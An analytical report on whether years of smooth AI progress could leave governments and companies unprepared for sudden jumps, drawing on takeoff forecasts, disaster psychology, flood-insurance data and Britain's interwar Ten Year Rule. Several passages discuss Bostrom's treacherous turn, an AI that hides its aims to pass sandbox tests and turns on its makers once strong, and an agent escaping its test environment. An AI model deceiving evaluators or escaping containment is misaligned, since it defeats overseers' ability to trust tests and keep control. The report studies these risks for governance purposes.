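# Could smooth early AI progress leave governance less prepared for sudden change?

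## What is the worry, and what counts as a discontinuity?

AI governance consists of the laws, company policies, technical standards and public bodies through which people steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Most of it is new, and the people who built it had to guess how quickly the technology would change. One recurring worry is that gradual, mostly harmless progress leads them to guess wrong. Regulators, AI companies and the public may get used to steady change, set their rules and budgets to match, and then be poorly equipped for a sudden change. Others make a serious case that gradual progress gives institutions something to learn from, and that they could hardly prepare without it.

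The worry is a chain of four claims:

1. For some years AI improves smoothly and does little visible harm.
2. People infer that it will go on that way.
3. Institutions rest their rules, budgets and response times on that inference, a habit that goes here by the name of planning for continuity.
4. A break then comes, and the institutions lack the legal powers, information or plans that they need.

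All four have to hold, and evidence for one does little to support the next. Psychological evidence that people expect calm to continue, for example, doesn't show that legislatures do. A legislature that plans for continuity may never face a discontinuity, or may have powers flexible enough that its earlier complacency does little harm when one occurs.

The phrase "smooth and mostly harmless" also combines two records that can reassure people: what AI systems can do at each date, and how much harm they have caused. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a page by AI Impacts, a research project that studies past technologies for clues about AI, gives the example of boats, which can improve continuously and still either reach the next island or fail to. Suppose the island is 100 kilometres away and the range of the best boat grows by 5 kilometres a year. For nineteen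 years nobody lands. An islander who counts only landings has the same record of zero in year nineteen as in year one, while one who tracks the boats' range knows that a landing is a year away. The absence of harm is therefore much weaker evidence than capability about what comes next, although it is probably the record that most voters and politicians notice.

### Speed and continuity

In this report, progress is smooth when it stays close to earlier trends, whether they are shallow or steep. A discontinuity, or jump, is a single step far above the trend. An acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of progress. A technology can therefore progress quickly without progressing smoothly, and vice versa.

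*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares continuous AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each spot is barely higher or lower than the spot a millimetre away but skiing down is still dangerous. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year. This forecast doesn't require a sudden jump, but a government that started on a major law at the 20% mark and took four years to pass and staff it would finish after those systems had arrived.

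Slow, steady progress can also be followed by a sudden jump. For centuries, messages crossed the Atlantic faster only as ships gradually became faster. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) estimates that the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, brought about 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate.

Much of the older debate concerns takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (minutes to days). In a 2018 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano instead defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

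The label "slow" can mislead, because Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest economic change that anyone has lived through. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year doubling takes about 23 years. Four years would count as moderate in Bostrom's scheme. Christiano's test is whether a period of very fast growth comes before a period of extremely fast growth.

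AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies the same ratio to estimates of past world output and finds only two apparent violations, both in or near prehistory. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without ever having doubled in as few as 4,000 years before, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. The figures for those millennia are sparse. The Industrial Revolution counts as slow by this test, so a "slow" change can still cause great upheaval.

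World output is also a late indicator. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum essay, points out that AI could advance gradually while its share of the economy stayed too small to affect the total much. For example, suppose AI starts as a thousandth of an economy of size 100 and grows fivefold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output reaches about 103, 108, 122 and 175 in the first four years, then 428 in the fifth. Because output more than doubles in the fifth year after rising by only 75% over the previous four, the economy fails Christiano's test and the takeoff counts as fast, even though the AI part grew at a constant rate. Anyone who watched only economic statistics would have had perhaps a year of clear notice.

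### Measuring a jump

For the size of a single step, AI Impacts has a more direct measure, which it sets out in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Take the progress since the last data point, divide it by the earlier yearly rate, and subtract the years that really passed:

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

In its example, a quantity that had been growing by 2 units a year rose from 600 to 800 in five years. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken 100 years. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years.

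The same arithmetic works for a capability index, a single score that combines many AI benchmarks so that models can be compared over time. Suppose the index has risen 10 points a year and one release adds 50, or five years of progress at the earlier rate. If the release comes a few weeks after its predecessor, the jump is close to five years. If it comes a full year later, the jump is four years, because one year of progress was expected anyway.

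An acceleration can produce the same gain gradually. If an index goes from rising 10 points a year to rising 20, after five years it will be 50 points above its old trend line. The one-release jump would have put it at the same level, but the acceleration provides five years of readings along the way.

The measure depends heavily on choices that the data do not settle. Chess is a mild example. AI Impacts first estimated that the ratings of chess programs made a jump of a bit over five years in 2007. Its fuller study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, instead found a four-year jump in 2008. Part of that jump arose because the Swedish association that rates programs by playing them against one another moved some of them to a faster computer at the same time as a strong new program entered the list.

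The choice of trend matters even more for ships. The giant steamship *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. The choice of quantity matters too. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons brought roughly 7,000 years of progress in energy released per unit of weight, but no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

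Two of the project's conventions matter for governance. The first is that progress is measured against the old trend, even after a stall. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes up the whole century's expected progress in one step, the formula gives a jump of zero, because the step only returns the technology to that trend. An agency that had cut its staff during the stall would still have to deal with the sudden change. The second convention excludes first appearances. The number of scooters of a new brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, and any such step is infinitely large by the formula. AI Impacts reasons that an important new ability would normally show up in some broader quantity that people already track, such as profit per unit of resources. That is reasonable for historical research, but a regulator whose test for a dangerous skill has returned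 zero for years still has no rate to extrapolate from.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly caused a jump equal to a century or more of progress at the previous rate on at least one trend. It chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they should be less frequent in technology generally. It found no convincing argument that AI is an exception, but called the question open. Its threshold of interest was ten years of progress, which is coarse for assessing governance. The four-year jump in chess fell below that threshold, though a regulator that revises its rules every three years would have noticed it.

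### Smooth against inputs, abrupt against the calendar

All these figures measure progress against time, but AI developers often measure it against inputs. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out a Google DeepMind safety plan that assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. They explicitly do not assume that progress will be smooth over calendar time.

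Progress can be smooth relative to inputs but sudden in calendar time. Suppose that the index gains 10 points whenever inputs grow tenfold, and that inputs grow tenfold each year. If AI systems then take over much of the research and effective inputs grow 100,000-fold within twelve months, the index gains 50 points that year instead of 10. The new model is exactly on the old trend line when the index is plotted against inputs, but four years ahead of the trend when it is plotted against dates.

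Shah and colleagues see a significant chance of a large jump in AI progress relative to calendar time if AI reaches expert level at machine-learning research. They propose handing much of the safety work to AI as well, so that the effort spent on checking new systems grows along with the effort spent on building them. That may work for a laboratory, which can monitor its own inputs, but it would not speed up legislatures and courts, which run on calendar time.

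The plan also tolerates sudden gains, as long as they are rare, each affects a narrow skill, and none takes a model from incapable to reliable at a task in one step. It still requires foresight, but it treats past trends as enough to justify preparing for the next few steps up in scale and leaving more powerful systems for later.

### Threshold effects

Capability can also rise smoothly, by any measure, while its consequences do not. A threshold effect is a large change in consequences that a small change in capability brings about. The boat and the island are one example. Long tasks are another, and the arithmetic is simple. If a system completes each step of a task with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. For fifty steps:

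| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |

A nine-point gain in reliability can turn a system that almost never finishes a task into one that usually does. Shah and colleagues review research that traces many apparent leaps in language models to all-or-nothing scoring, where an answer earns credit only if every part is right. With partial credit, the improvement often looks gradual. They rightly add that researchers may find a suitable partial-credit score only in hindsight, and that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice, since an attacker who needs fifty steps to work gains nothing if only forty-nine do.

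AI Impacts replies with an economic argument. If guns became a hundred times more useful once bullets passed 500 metres per second, manufacturers would pay almost a hundred times more to reach that speed. The first such gun would be very expensive, so value for money would rise without a jump. When people can see a threshold and profit from crossing it, they spend most of the potential gain on getting there. This is a good argument about things customers pay for, but it is much weaker for by-products, such as a model's ability to escape a test environment. No firm pays more to get that ability, so market spending doesn't make its arrival gradual.

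Shah and colleagues call threshold effects the most compelling of the arguments for future jumps, but expect them to matter little because other technologies often have thresholds and rarely jump. Their conclusion is about general capability, and crossing a single threshold in a narrow area such as hacking could strain a government without showing up in any general index.

### The research feedback loop

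Unlike most technologies, AI can help make its own next version. Better systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the stages of this process at one company. Until 2023, people there wrote code much as they would at any other technology firm. Then they began copying short snippets from chatbots. From 2025, AI agents wrote and edited whole files, and current agents run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In a further stage, not yet reached, agents would build and train their successors.

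Each round of such a loop is only a little faster than the last, so there is no actual jump. AI Impacts concedes that if the rounds shorten quickly enough, the result would look much like a discontinuity. It also notes that feedback loops are everywhere and that very few come to dominate.

Whether this one would depends on a race between two quantities. In a standard growth model that Shah and colleagues use, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and A stands for the efficiency of AI software. The model reduces to:

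growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last and growth accelerates, while if β is larger, each doubling takes longer and growth slows. Estimates of the ratio of λ to β are close to 1. For computer chess, the field with the best data, the estimated ratio is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other areas of software, the median estimate is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model overstates the chance of accelerating growth in one respect, because real AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as thought, and understates it in another, because the stock of computers is growing.

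A weaker form of the loop is already running. METR, an outside evaluator with access to company data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributed about 80% of that acceleration to AI assistance. This is an acceleration, not a jump, but it shortens lead time, the interval between seeing that a dangerous capability is coming and its arrival. At twice the pace, a capability that was four years away would arrive in two.

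### Less prepared than what?

Preparedness means having the information, legal powers, staff and rehearsed plans to respond in time. Whether smooth progress lowers preparedness depends on what that progress is compared with, so two people can disagree about the worry because they are making different comparisons.

The first comparison is between a smooth history and one in which the same capabilities arrive in the same years, but with a few serious accidents. A limited incident that shows a larger danger is real is called a warning shot. Several warning shots might produce emergency powers, budgets and practised staff that a smooth history would not. The worry is most plausible in this comparison. But accidents hurt people, and a legislature that acts after one may write a law that fits only that accident.

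A plateau is harder to judge. If AI had stalled for those years, or seemed to, institutions would have had weaker systems to study and less reason to hire anyone, but also more time before they needed the results. The effect depends largely on how the stall ends. If progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, the extra years help anyone who used them to prepare. If it catches up in one step, a government that mistook the stall for a permanent limit could be worse off than one that had seen steady progress throughout.

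The remaining alternative is a sudden arrival, in which powerful AI appears in a world that has had no weaker version of it. There would be no incident reports, experienced evaluators or draft laws. Smooth progress almost certainly leaves governance better prepared than a sudden arrival would, and Christiano's case for the benefits of a slow takeoff is strongest in this comparison. No government can now face a fully sudden arrival, because years of early progress have already happened.

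## Why might a smooth record lead institutions to prepare less?

Part of the worry is that people may take years of calm as a sign that the calm will continue, and that institutions may then plan on that basis. This can happen without anyone being careless, and in the best-known account everyone follows the evidence.

### A lesson that holds until it fails

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical world in which AI gradually comes to run trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. Occasionally a driverless truck crashes or a drone fires on civilians. Investigators trace the accidents to errors of judgement by the AI, and engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents. After years of this, people conclude from good statistics that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is."

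A research group then begins to get promising results with a generally intelligent machine. The researchers test it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. It behaves well, and its behaviour improves as it becomes more intelligent. Anyone who objects to releasing it is in a weak position, because earlier alarmists were repeatedly wrong and smarter machines have had fewer accidents. Large industries also depend on the work, and many people think it vital to national competitiveness and military security. The researchers have waited most of a century for this and the latest test results are excellent, so they release the machine, and it turns against them.

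In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough. If its goals conflict with those of its makers, cooperating while weak may be the best way to achieve its own goals, and its good behaviour then shows little except that it is still weak. The turn can also happen without deception from the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do that only by giving helpful answers and earning money, but later it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its earlier good behaviour was genuine but still a poor guide to what it would do later.

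The lesson in the story persuades people because it is true while the machines are fairly weak. Much of the pressure to release the machine also comes from the money and careers at stake, so firms and scientists might push ahead even if they all understood the statistical problem. An institution could therefore be unprepared even though many of the people inside it had seen the danger.

John Danaher, who discussed the argument on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), thought the chapter containing this scenario was the most important in the book and expected critics to attack its reasoning as a weak point. The scenario shows that a good record can precede a disaster, but not how often that happens.

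### Plateaus and lost credibility

In Bostrom's story, AI keeps improving until the end. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, was more concerned about a plateau. Investors might lose patience if profits failed to appear, or the current way of building AI might prove unsuited to important tasks, forcing researchers to switch to another. Leicht expected any such stall to be temporary and thought it would do harm in two ways.

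The first reason is political. With little new to see, politicians lose interest in regulating AI, while firms press them to remove existing rules so that progress can start again. People who had warned of fast-growing danger also appear to have been wrong. Leicht compares them to the boy who cried wolf, because policymakers may come to distrust these people's past and future recommendations. The disappointed reaction to OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 suggests that talk of a stall may start easily.

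During a plateau in AI progress, resources that developers could use keep accumulating. Chips get cheaper, energy supply grows and more people train as engineers, partly for reasons unconnected with AI. If the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two years, it grows eightfold over a six-year plateau, and the first successful new method can use all of it at once. Leicht adds that society will have become readier to adopt AI. The serious weaknesses of early chatbots hardly mattered because few people depended on them. A new generation of systems could spread through offices and phones that already use AI, so its early faults would do more damage. If it also worked on different principles, some of the safety methods developed for earlier systems might not work on it.

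This account of a plateau is plausible, but it gives limited support to the worry about smooth progress. Leicht says that policymakers and the public might have enough time to adjust if progress were linear. The point about lost credibility applies best to smooth progress, because a forecaster who predicts a sudden break looks just as wrong after five years of steady improvement as after five years of stagnation. Leicht therefore advises advocates to hedge their forecasts and governments to build up expert staff, who would be useful whichever way progress went.

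There is some evidence that false alarms harm credibility less than the fable suggests. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. People in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the needless evacuation was only a minor factor in people's decisions about whether to leave again. But hurricane forecasters have two advantages that someone predicting an unprecedented jump in AI lacks. They have issued many correct warnings, and anyone can see that a storm that missed was still a real storm.

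### Small steps and large reviews

Gradual progress may also escape scrutiny because it never presents anyone with one large decision. During the development of the atomic bomb, physicists worked out whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely. Experts at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, examined fears that its experiments could cause a catastrophe and found no basis for them. In both cases, people could demand an answer before someone set off the bomb or started the machine. When each month's AI system is only slightly better than the last, no single release stands out as the time to demand one.

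Small risks can still add up. Suppose a company releases twenty systems one after another, each with a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster, and the law requires an outside review of any release whose risk exceeds 1%. No release triggers a review, although the chance of at least one disaster over the series is about 9.5%. If the company had made the same progress in a single release with a 9.5% risk, the law would have required a review, probably a strict one.

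Small steps also make development safer, because engineers who change a little at a time can more easily see what has changed and are more likely to catch a fault before it grows. But this benefit depends on somebody checking, and on what reviewers compare each system with. If they compare it only with its immediate predecessor, they may approve a long series of changes whose combined effect they would have rejected. If the law in the example had instead been based on all the risk added since the last full review, the third release would have triggered one.

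### What eight smooth years can show

All these arguments depend on a smooth record reassuring people more than it should. An invented example helps show how much reassurance is justified.

Suppose first that the chance of a jump is the same every year but unknown. An analyst expresses her uncertainty as a Beta(1,9) distribution, a standard way of spreading belief over the possible values of a probability. Its average is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), so she begins with an estimate of 10% a year. Each year without a jump adds one to the second number. After eight smooth years she has Beta(1,17), whose average is 1 ÷ 18, or about 5.6%. On this model, smooth years are evidence that a jump is less likely, so an agency could reasonably cut its emergency budget somewhat.

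Now add a rival model, in which no jump can occur until AI automates AI research. In the year when that happens, the chance of a jump is 50%. The analyst begins by giving the two models even odds. The rival model implies eight smooth years with certainty, as long as research has not yet been automated. Under the steady model, the probability of eight smooth years is the average of (1 − p)⁸ over the Beta(1,9) distribution, which comes to 9/17, or about 53%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, then gives:

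belief in the rival model = (0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.53) ≈ 65%

Her estimates for particular years are averages of the two models, weighted by how far she believes each one:

| | At the start | After eight smooth years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a jump if the steady model is right | 10% | 5.6% |
| Belief in the rival model | 50% | 65% |
| Estimated chance of a jump in an ordinary year | 5% | 1.9% |
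| Estimated chance in the year when AI automates research | 30% | 35% |

Eight years without a jump have made her less worried about ordinary years and slightly more worried about the year of automation. If the risk were the same every year, a jump could have happened in any of those eight, so the smooth record is evidence against a steady risk. It isn't evidence against a risk that begins only with automation, and that explanation becomes more likely as the other becomes less likely.

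An official asking about next year can therefore reasonably worry less when automation is still far off. But using the 1.9% figure to set the budget for the year of automation would be a mistake.

The rise from 30% to 35% is less robust than the general pattern. If the analyst had initially given the rival model a 10% chance, her estimate for the year of automation would have fallen from 14% to 13%. She might also add a third model, in which progress stays smooth even after automation. It predicts the eight years exactly as well as the rival does, so she can't use the record to tell them apart. If she gives all three models equal odds, her estimate rises from 20% to 21%. In each version, eight smooth years hardly change her estimate for the year of automation, which is the one that matters most. Evidence about the mechanism, such as measurements of how much AI speeds up research, could change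 it much more.

The treacherous turn is a harder case because the dangerous system can itself affect the evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks a new system is 80% likely to be trustworthy, and trustworthy systems pass the sandbox tests 99% of the time. If an untrustworthy system would pass 95% of the time by hiding its aims, a pass raises the evaluator's confidence only from 80% to 81%.

In a 2016 passage quoted in the online reference entry *Treacherous Turn*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that a system with limited resources would find it easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because a web of lies soon becomes complicated. Bad systems would then tend to reveal their bad values early, which some call the "sordid stumble". If an untrustworthy system passes a test only 30% of the time and a trustworthy one always passes, a pass raises an evaluator's confidence that the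 system is trustworthy from 80% to 93%. The dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel is thus largely about how often a bad system would pass. That depends on factors such as how complex human values are and whether it is easier to train a system to be capable than to be well-intentioned.

### How people learn about rare dangers

Unlike the analyst, most people don't revise their beliefs by formula, and psychologists have measured what they do instead. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in which 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa, made a series of choices between two gambles for small sums of real money. Half of the students read the odds. The others could press two buttons on a screen as often as they liked to see what each paid, before making one choice that counted.

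One pair of gambles closely resembles a decision about insurance. Participants could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which loses 3.2 points on average. Of the students who had read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had learned the odds by pressing buttons.

The main reason was that the students stopped sampling too soon. The typical student pressed 15 times, or about seven times for each button, and seven presses will miss a 10% event almost half the time. Across the six problems, 78% of the students who sampled saw the rare event less often than its odds implied. In the insurance-like problem, all twelve students who had seen the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the other thirteen. Recent results also influenced choices more than early ones. The second half of a student's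 presses predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

Later researchers disagreed about what this shows. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that the whole effect might be sampling error, meaning that the students reasoned well enough but from samples in which the rare event had seldom come up. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that people give rare events too little weight even beyond what sampling error explains. An agency that deals with floods can greatly reduce sampling error by pooling the records of many rivers over many decades. AI has only one short history, so even officials with no psychological bias would be working from very few observations.

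The same experiment also gives a reason to doubt the worry. People who read about rare events tend to give them too much weight. Given a choice between a 2.5% chance of 32 points and a 25% chance of 3 points, 64% of those who read the odds chose the 32-point gamble, compared with 12% of those who sampled outcomes instead. So far, people know of catastrophic jumps in AI only from descriptions in books, scenarios and expert warnings. Hertwig and colleagues compare parents, who read that a vaccine causes seizures in about one child in 14,000, with doctors, who have vaccinated many children and seen almost no seizures. On AI, voters who have read alarming articles may resemble the parents, while engineers and officials who use the systems every day resemble the doctors. Those voters could easily be too worried rather than too calm.

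Experience may eventually outweigh a warning, though. In another experiment, people chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. At first most preferred the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds of feedback they switched to the gamble. If people respond to AI in the same way, they would heed a warning less with each harmless year of use.

These findings support the second claim in the chain, that people infer future calm from past calm. But the participants were students choosing for themselves with a few dollars at stake, so the findings don't show whether an organisation would do the same.

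### Near misses

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors, including people whose job is to think about failure, to rate the manager of a project. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and was a near miss in a third, meaning that chance had helped to prevent failure. Participants rated the manager who got lucky about as highly as the one whose mission simply succeeded, and both ratings differed significantly from those of the manager whose mission failed.

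In a second set of studies, people who knew of an earlier near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. An agency's staff might therefore have an accurate risk estimate and still decide as though the danger had shrunk.

The effect has held up reasonably well in later studies. A team that included Dillon and Tinsley found that both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss (Newswise, *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*). Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, ran four more studies and attributed such choices to base-rate neglect, which means focusing on the details of one case and ignoring how often such cases go wrong.

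But how people interpret a near miss can reverse this effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people remember as disasters that didn't happen, from "vulnerable" ones, which they remember as disasters that almost did. Resilient near misses make people less careful. Vulnerable ones, which typically include some visible sign of the harm that could have followed, make people more likely to protect themselves than resilient ones do. An AI agent that gets out of its test environment and does no damage could be remembered either way, since a company might present the incident as proof that the safeguards worked and a critic might present it as proof that they failed.

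Leaders can influence whether people read a near miss as a success or a warning. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports an analysis of in-flight anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. The agency was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed the importance of the projects and of safety. Because this evidence comes from the records of a working institution, it is more relevant here than most laboratory results. It suggests that managers can counteract complacency, at least in an organisation that already logs its anomalies.

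The work on near misses supports the second claim and partly supports the third. If an organisation rates lucky managers as highly as careful ones, it will presumably promote and fund both. A near miss at least leaves something to examine, but under the analyst's rival model there might be no near misses before the first jump.

### Flood insurance after the flood

The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns American homeowners. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) comb ​ines flood insurance records from across the United States with a list of large regional floods, which hit nearly every county in the data at least once. Homeowners decide each year whether to buy the insurance, and the federal government sets its price, which barely changes after a flood. A sudden rise in purchases therefore reflects a change in what people expect, or at least in what is on their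 minds.

After a flood, the share of homeowners with flood insurance in affected communities rose by as much as 9%, then declined steadily until the effect was no longer detectable after nine years. Most of these communities had decades of flood records and detailed public risk maps, so residents could learn almost nothing new about the odds from one more flood. When Gallagher simulated homeowners who made full use of fifty years of flood history, he could not reproduce the rise and fall. People acted as if recent floods mattered much more than older ones.

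Homeowners may forget past floods. They may also move away, and the new owners may consider only the floods they have lived through. Gallagher could not fully separate the two explanations, but insurance fell back faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, which suggests that newcomers played some part. Staff turnover could have the same effect in an agency, even if nobody forgot anything. Long-term contracts are a natural remedy for either problem, and Gallagher mentions multi-year policies and automatic renewal as ways to keep insurance at its post-flood level.

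Disasters elsewhere also lead people to prepare, though less than their own do. After a flood, flood insurance purchases in communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with the flooded one rose by about a third as much as they did there, and the effect lasted six years. Within a television market, the increase did not depend on distance from the flood or on whether the two places had similar flood histories, so viewers were evidently responding to the news coverage and not to its relevance. By the same logic, an AI accident in one country might prompt some preparation in others, whether or not they faced the same risk.

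*What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014), using data from 153 Georgia counties from 1978 to 2010, likewise found that floods increase insurance purchases but that the effect soon fades. According to *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households* (2024), more than two-thirds of American properties exposed to floods probably have no flood insurance.

Here too, the evidence bears mainly on the second claim, and only on part of it. The studies show that the extra caution produced by a disaster fades during calm periods, but not that caution falls below its ordinary level. An AI office set up after an accident might decline as flood insurance coverage does, but the flood studies provide no clear precedent for an office set up because of a forecast, without an accident.

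### Do voters punish preparation?

Governments answer to voters, so the third claim depends partly on what voters reward. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and national swings in each election.

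Disaster relief won votes. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. These are averages for projects the government chose to fund, and additional projects would probably return less. Even so, federal spending favored relief, which averaged $3.05 billion a year from 1985 to 2004, compared with $195 million for preparedness.

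Whether voters rewarded disaster spending depended on who received the money. They rewarded payments to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not collective relief, such as grants to clear debris. The data give little support to the idea that voters ignore preparedness because they are short-sighted. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes, nor did the largest ones, and looking only at spending in the year before the election made little difference. Voters' preference for individual payments is discouraging for AI policy, where nearly all preparation is collective, such as a ministry hiring people to test models.

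*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the view that voters don't care about prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% said they would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% would do the reverse. A second survey of 2,104 people in 2023, when Covid was less on people's minds, gave similar results. Respondents also judged hypothetical governors who were running for re-election and had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster policy. Spending more on prevention helped a candidate 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

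People may give survey answers that make them look good, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at actual votes. They found eleven referendums solely about disaster preparation that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects in a similar period. Eleven is a small sample, and some of the votes took place soon after a disaster, when support may have been unusually high.

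The two sets of results are compatible, because people in the surveys and referendums knew exactly what they were being offered, while few voters in the elections that Healy and Malhotra studied can have known how much the president had spent on flood defences in their county. Officials may also misjudge the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Politicians would then have little incentive to prepare, even though voters would support it, because voters rarely see the preparation and are even less likely to see its success. This explanation is better supported than public indifference, and more hopeful, since publicity could partly correct the problem.

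Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports a study which found that voters' opposition to this spending was explained by a lack of information about its advantages over relief, not by a lack of personal experience of disasters. So a disaster may lead people to insure their own homes, as Gallagher found, without increasing their support for public preparation. If that is right, AI policy loses less public support from a smooth record than the worry assumes.

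### From recurring hazards to an unprecedented one

This research supports the second claim fairly well for ordinary hazards. The evidence on NASA's staff and on elected officials' incentives partly supports the third. None of the research tests the fourth claim, that institutions that had planned for continuity lacked what they needed when sudden change came. Floods and AI differ in several ways that affect how far the other findings apply to AI.

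Researchers can call homeowners overconfident because they know roughly how often rivers flood, but nobody knows the chance of a sudden jump in AI. If concern declines after a run of smooth years, the cause might be the bias that Hertwig and colleagues measured, or it might be sound reasoning, like that of an analyst who has lowered an estimate from 10% to 5.6%. The behavioural studies give good reason to expect that people will relax, but not to conclude that they have relaxed too much.

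People who ignore a recurring hazard are also reminded of it when it returns. In Gallagher's data, insurance rose as much after a second flood as after the first. People get no such reminder of a hazard that has never occurred, so a mistaken sense of safety could last until the event itself. This makes the worry stronger for AI than for floods.

Institutions have some advantages over the homeowners and students in these studies, since they can keep archives, hire specialists and bind their successors. But they also face pressures that the studies didn't include. No industry in the studies stood to gain if people stayed calm, as the AI and robotics firms do in Bostrom's story, and no one had to decide whether a precaution was worth falling behind a foreign rival.

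The flood and laboratory studies differ from Bostrom's story most deeply in why people make mistakes. Gallagher treats the chance of a flood as constant over fifty years, and the gambles in the laboratory had fixed odds. In such settings people go wrong by using too little of the record, and remembering more of it would correct the error. The people in Bostrom's story remember the record well, but they face a regime shift, a change in how a system behaves that makes its past record a poor guide to its future. More years of data from before the shift would only make them more confident. Closer parallels are institutions that studied a calm period carefully and were still unprepared when it ended, as many were before the financial crisis of 2008.

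## What happened when past institutions planned on calm continuing?

The third and fourth claims in the chain are that institutions write rules that assume calm will continue, and that they then lack what they need when it ends. Experiments and insurance records can't test these claims, but the histories of institutions that planned on calm can provide a partial test. British governments between the world wars are the clearest example, because ministers put the assumption in writing.

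### Britain's Ten Year Rule

The First World War raised Britain's public debt from about 25% of national income to about 135%. Interest on the debt cost more than £300 million a year for most of the 1920s, compared with about £20 million in 1913, and the government also had new social programmes to pay for. In August 1919, the prime minister, David Lloyd George, told Parliament that only armaments offered room for large savings, as Duncan Weldon recounts in *The fourth arm of defence* (Engelsberg Ideas). That same month, ministers told the army, navy and air force to draw up their budgets assuming that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years and would need no expeditionary force. War looked remote because the Treaty of Versailles had stripped Germany of its air force and most of its army, and the other great naval powers had fought on Britain's side.

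At first the assumption had an end date. According to Hansard (1923), the record of parliamentary debates, the prime minister confirmed in 1923 that the services were still to expect no great war for ten years from 1919, which left about six years. In 1924 another prime minister described the same instruction, with the proviso that the services should be able to expand their trained units in an emergency (Hansard, 1924).

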